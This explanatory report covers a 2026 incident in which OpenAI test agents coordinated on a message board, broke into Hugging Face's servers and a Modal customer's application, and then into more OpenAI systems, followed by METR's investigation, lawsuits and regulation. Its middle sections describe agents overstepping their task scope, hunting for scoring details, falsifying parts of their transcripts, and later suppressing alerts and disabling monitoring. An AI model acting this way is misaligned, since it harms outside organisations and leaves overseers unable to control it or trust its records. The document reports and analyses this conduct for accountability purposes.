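The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The agents also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used several accounts on other services. They then broke into more of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

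Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

### What METR established

OpenAI invited in METR, a non-profit evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

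OpenAI (2026) had said in July that the models were looking for the answers to their test. METR found that they were mainly looking for information about how it was scored. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they wrongly predicted that the scoring software would check how they had got their answers. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but still took part.

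METR said much less about OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI set the scope, which ran from 26 June to 13 July and left out the company's own investigation and planned remedies. METR could therefore describe what the agents did, but did not judge whether staff should have stopped them earlier. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes a removal.

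The evidence was also hard to work with. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. It disclosed that its investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions on drafting and redactions. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but investigators with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about future invitations.

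A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, made a similar point. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law might have to require it. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

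### What OpenAI acknowledged

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as METR's report, called the break-in a "warning shot", said it "should never have occurred" and described several missed chances to prevent it.

In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents caused an outage. The security team's repairs happened to wipe the message board, which the leaders of the response did not know existed. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

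OpenAI also runs software that scans its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be a little optimistic, since OpenAI made the estimate in late August, after studying the incident closely.

OpenAI paused some training of new models, and at the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Under a new rule for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These measures are real burdens, but OpenAI imposed them on itself and can decide when to end them.

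### Promises tied to release

Most of OpenAI's published promises concerned models it was about to release. The agents caused the damage before that stage, and OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the attack.

Under the White House commitments of 2023, OpenAI promised to test its models before release, including for hacking ability. It was running such a test when the agents escaped. It also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft by outsiders, but that promise did not cover attacks by a model on other organizations.

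OpenAI's safety framework had a similar gap. The April 2025 version required safeguards before OpenAI deployed a model rated "High" for a danger such as hacking, but required them during development only for models rated "Critical", the next level up. OpenAI's agreement with California gave a safety committee the power to halt a release. That committee oversaw the review of the break-in, but this power would not have allowed it to stop a test.

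The Seoul commitments also covered developing a model, but they let OpenAI set the risk threshold at which it would stop. The break-in happened before the 2026 accord's controls on hacking and the Paris Call's shutdown promise, which covers internal use.

### Certificates, rankings and investors

No certificate or index seems to have identified the weakness in advance. The AI Safety Index's experts could read OpenAI's policies and survey answers but could not inspect its test environment. An auditor certifying a management system might have asked whether OpenAI had a procedure for security alerts. OpenAI had one, and on 27 June its staff used it and let the test continue.

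METR's Frontier Risk Report, which The Decoder described in July as recently published, came closer. It documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies. These incidents pointed to a danger across the industry but not to the particular flaws at OpenAI.

Investors had little public leverage because OpenAI has no listed shares, though some may have raised the break-in privately. On 29 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu noted that it was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company that can raise that much privately gives up little by waiting, and meanwhile avoids the disclosures that a listing requires.

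### The first lawsuit

On 23 July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the break-in as an example of why it was needed. The bill would require large developers to have the technical ability to throttle their systems. Congress had not passed it by early December.

The first lawsuit came on 29 September, when the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI's company and its controlling foundation in San Francisco. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to. It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data from Hugging Face's systems. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit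 with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*).

Duball called this a class action, but Bot Mutiny and Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describe a case brought by the non-profit itself. The computer crime law gives a right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computers or data. The agents entered Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's, so LASST may first have to show that it is entitled to bring the case.

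Hugging Face would not have that problem, but it has been working with OpenAI since July. OpenAI gave it special access to models for cyber defence, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Hugging Face may well be right to put security first, but working with OpenAI gives the company with the strongest claim reasons not to bring it.

### Can OpenAI say that its agents acted on their own?

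California's *CIV Code § 1714.46* (2025) rules out the simplest version of this defence, that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The bill seems to have met little resistance, as the California Assembly records that the Judiciary Committee passed it by 12 votes to 0. LASST relies on this section and argues that OpenAI is responsible as both developer and deployer of the agents.

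But the section only removes a defence, and LASST must still prove its case. The hardest element to prove under the computer crime law is probably "knowingly". OpenAI can argue, without blaming the agents' autonomy, that nobody at the company knew the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems until the attack was over.

LASST answers, according to Law360, that OpenAI already knew its agents were out of control. The events of late May and 27 June partly support this, because they show that some staff knew agents were getting past their restrictions, but they don't show that anyone expected an attack on another company. A court would also have to decide whose knowledge counts, which is the problem of many hands again. The team that saw the message board in May knew more than the people who handled the outage in July. Courts usually treat what employees learn in their work as known to the company,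 but it is less clear that they would combine several people's partial knowledge into one guilty state of mind.

The words "to the plaintiff" could also be a problem, since LASST's computers were not the ones attacked. An ordinary negligence claim would be easier for Hugging Face. It would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, not that OpenAI knew about the attack, and it could quote OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed.

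SB 53 covers the internal use of models, but a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also be reportable, but only in some circumstances.

### Earlier warnings and a same-day accord

On the day LASST sued, a New York Times report made it harder for OpenAI to present the break-in as a surprise. According to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

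OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also said OpenAI had slowed some research and needed to improve faster. This account comes from 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times report.

The employees, who were anonymous, complained about a lack of monitoring, though their emails do not show that they foresaw an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's own analysis in August had found that monitoring would have given more than a day's warning. The complaints and the analysis are more damaging together than either is alone. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the industry, predicted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that the report would be the main exhibit in any lawsuit.

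That same day, OpenAI and five other companies signed the 2026 accord at the White House. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company. Employees quoted in the Times report said he and the head of information security made most of the day-to-day security decisions. The accord did not require OpenAI to explain what it had done with the earlier warnings.

### Three dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI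 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Both could be true, because employees may become more cautious even if the company had a proper reason for the dismissals. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing what the three shared and what the rules allowed.

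METR depended on OpenAI's employees to answer questions and collect data about the break-in. In future investigations, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. The whistleblower protection in SB 53 may not help them, because it covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and METR is a private organisation.

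### California's suit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office had opened an investigation after the break-in. He argues that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

One of the state's claims is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers or interferes with the community as a whole. The state can make this claim without representing a particular victim, so Hugging Face's good relations with OpenAI are no obstacle. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered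 changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, and pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with Bonta's office. The comparison may be fair as a complaint about selective enforcement, but it is a risky legal argument, because if every lab had seen agents misbehave, OpenAI had more reason to expect it. A court could also find that the whole industry had taken too little care, as in the case of the tugboats without radios.

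The state has to show more than one bad episode. Bonta describes the break-in as one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure weakens OpenAI's argument that it has dealt with the problem since July.

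Much of this evidence came from OpenAI. A developer that had kept quiet would have been harder to sue, which gives other companies a reason to disclose less. Courts can reduce this problem by ordering a company to hand over unpublished documents, but someone must first know enough to bring a case.

Neither suit had reached a judgment by early December. OpenAI also faced the FTC's subpoena and the accord's December deadline for engaging an outside auditor.

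### What each response has supplied

| Response | Information | Judgement | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's disclosures, from 21 July | Supplied: a timeline, causes and missed warnings | OpenAI judged itself | Supplied: delayed training and new rules, all chosen by OpenAI |
| METR's investigation, 26 August | Supplied on the agents; OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside its scope | Supplied on the agents' behaviour only | None; METR has no power to impose any |
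| LASST's suit, 29 September | Pending: the court could order OpenAI to produce documents | Pending, perhaps starting with whether LASST may sue | Pending |
| New York Times report, 29 September | Supplied: emails and employees' accounts | Left to readers and officials | Supplied: bad publicity |
| 2026 accord, 29 September | Pending: a public roadmap; audit reports go to the board | Pending: OpenAI must engage an auditor by 31 December | No penalty |
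| Dismissals, 9 October | Two conflicting accounts | OpenAI decided; no outside ruling | Three researchers lost their jobs |
| California's suit, 16 November | Partly supplied by the state's investigation; more pending | Pending | Pending: court orders, penalties and surrender of profits |
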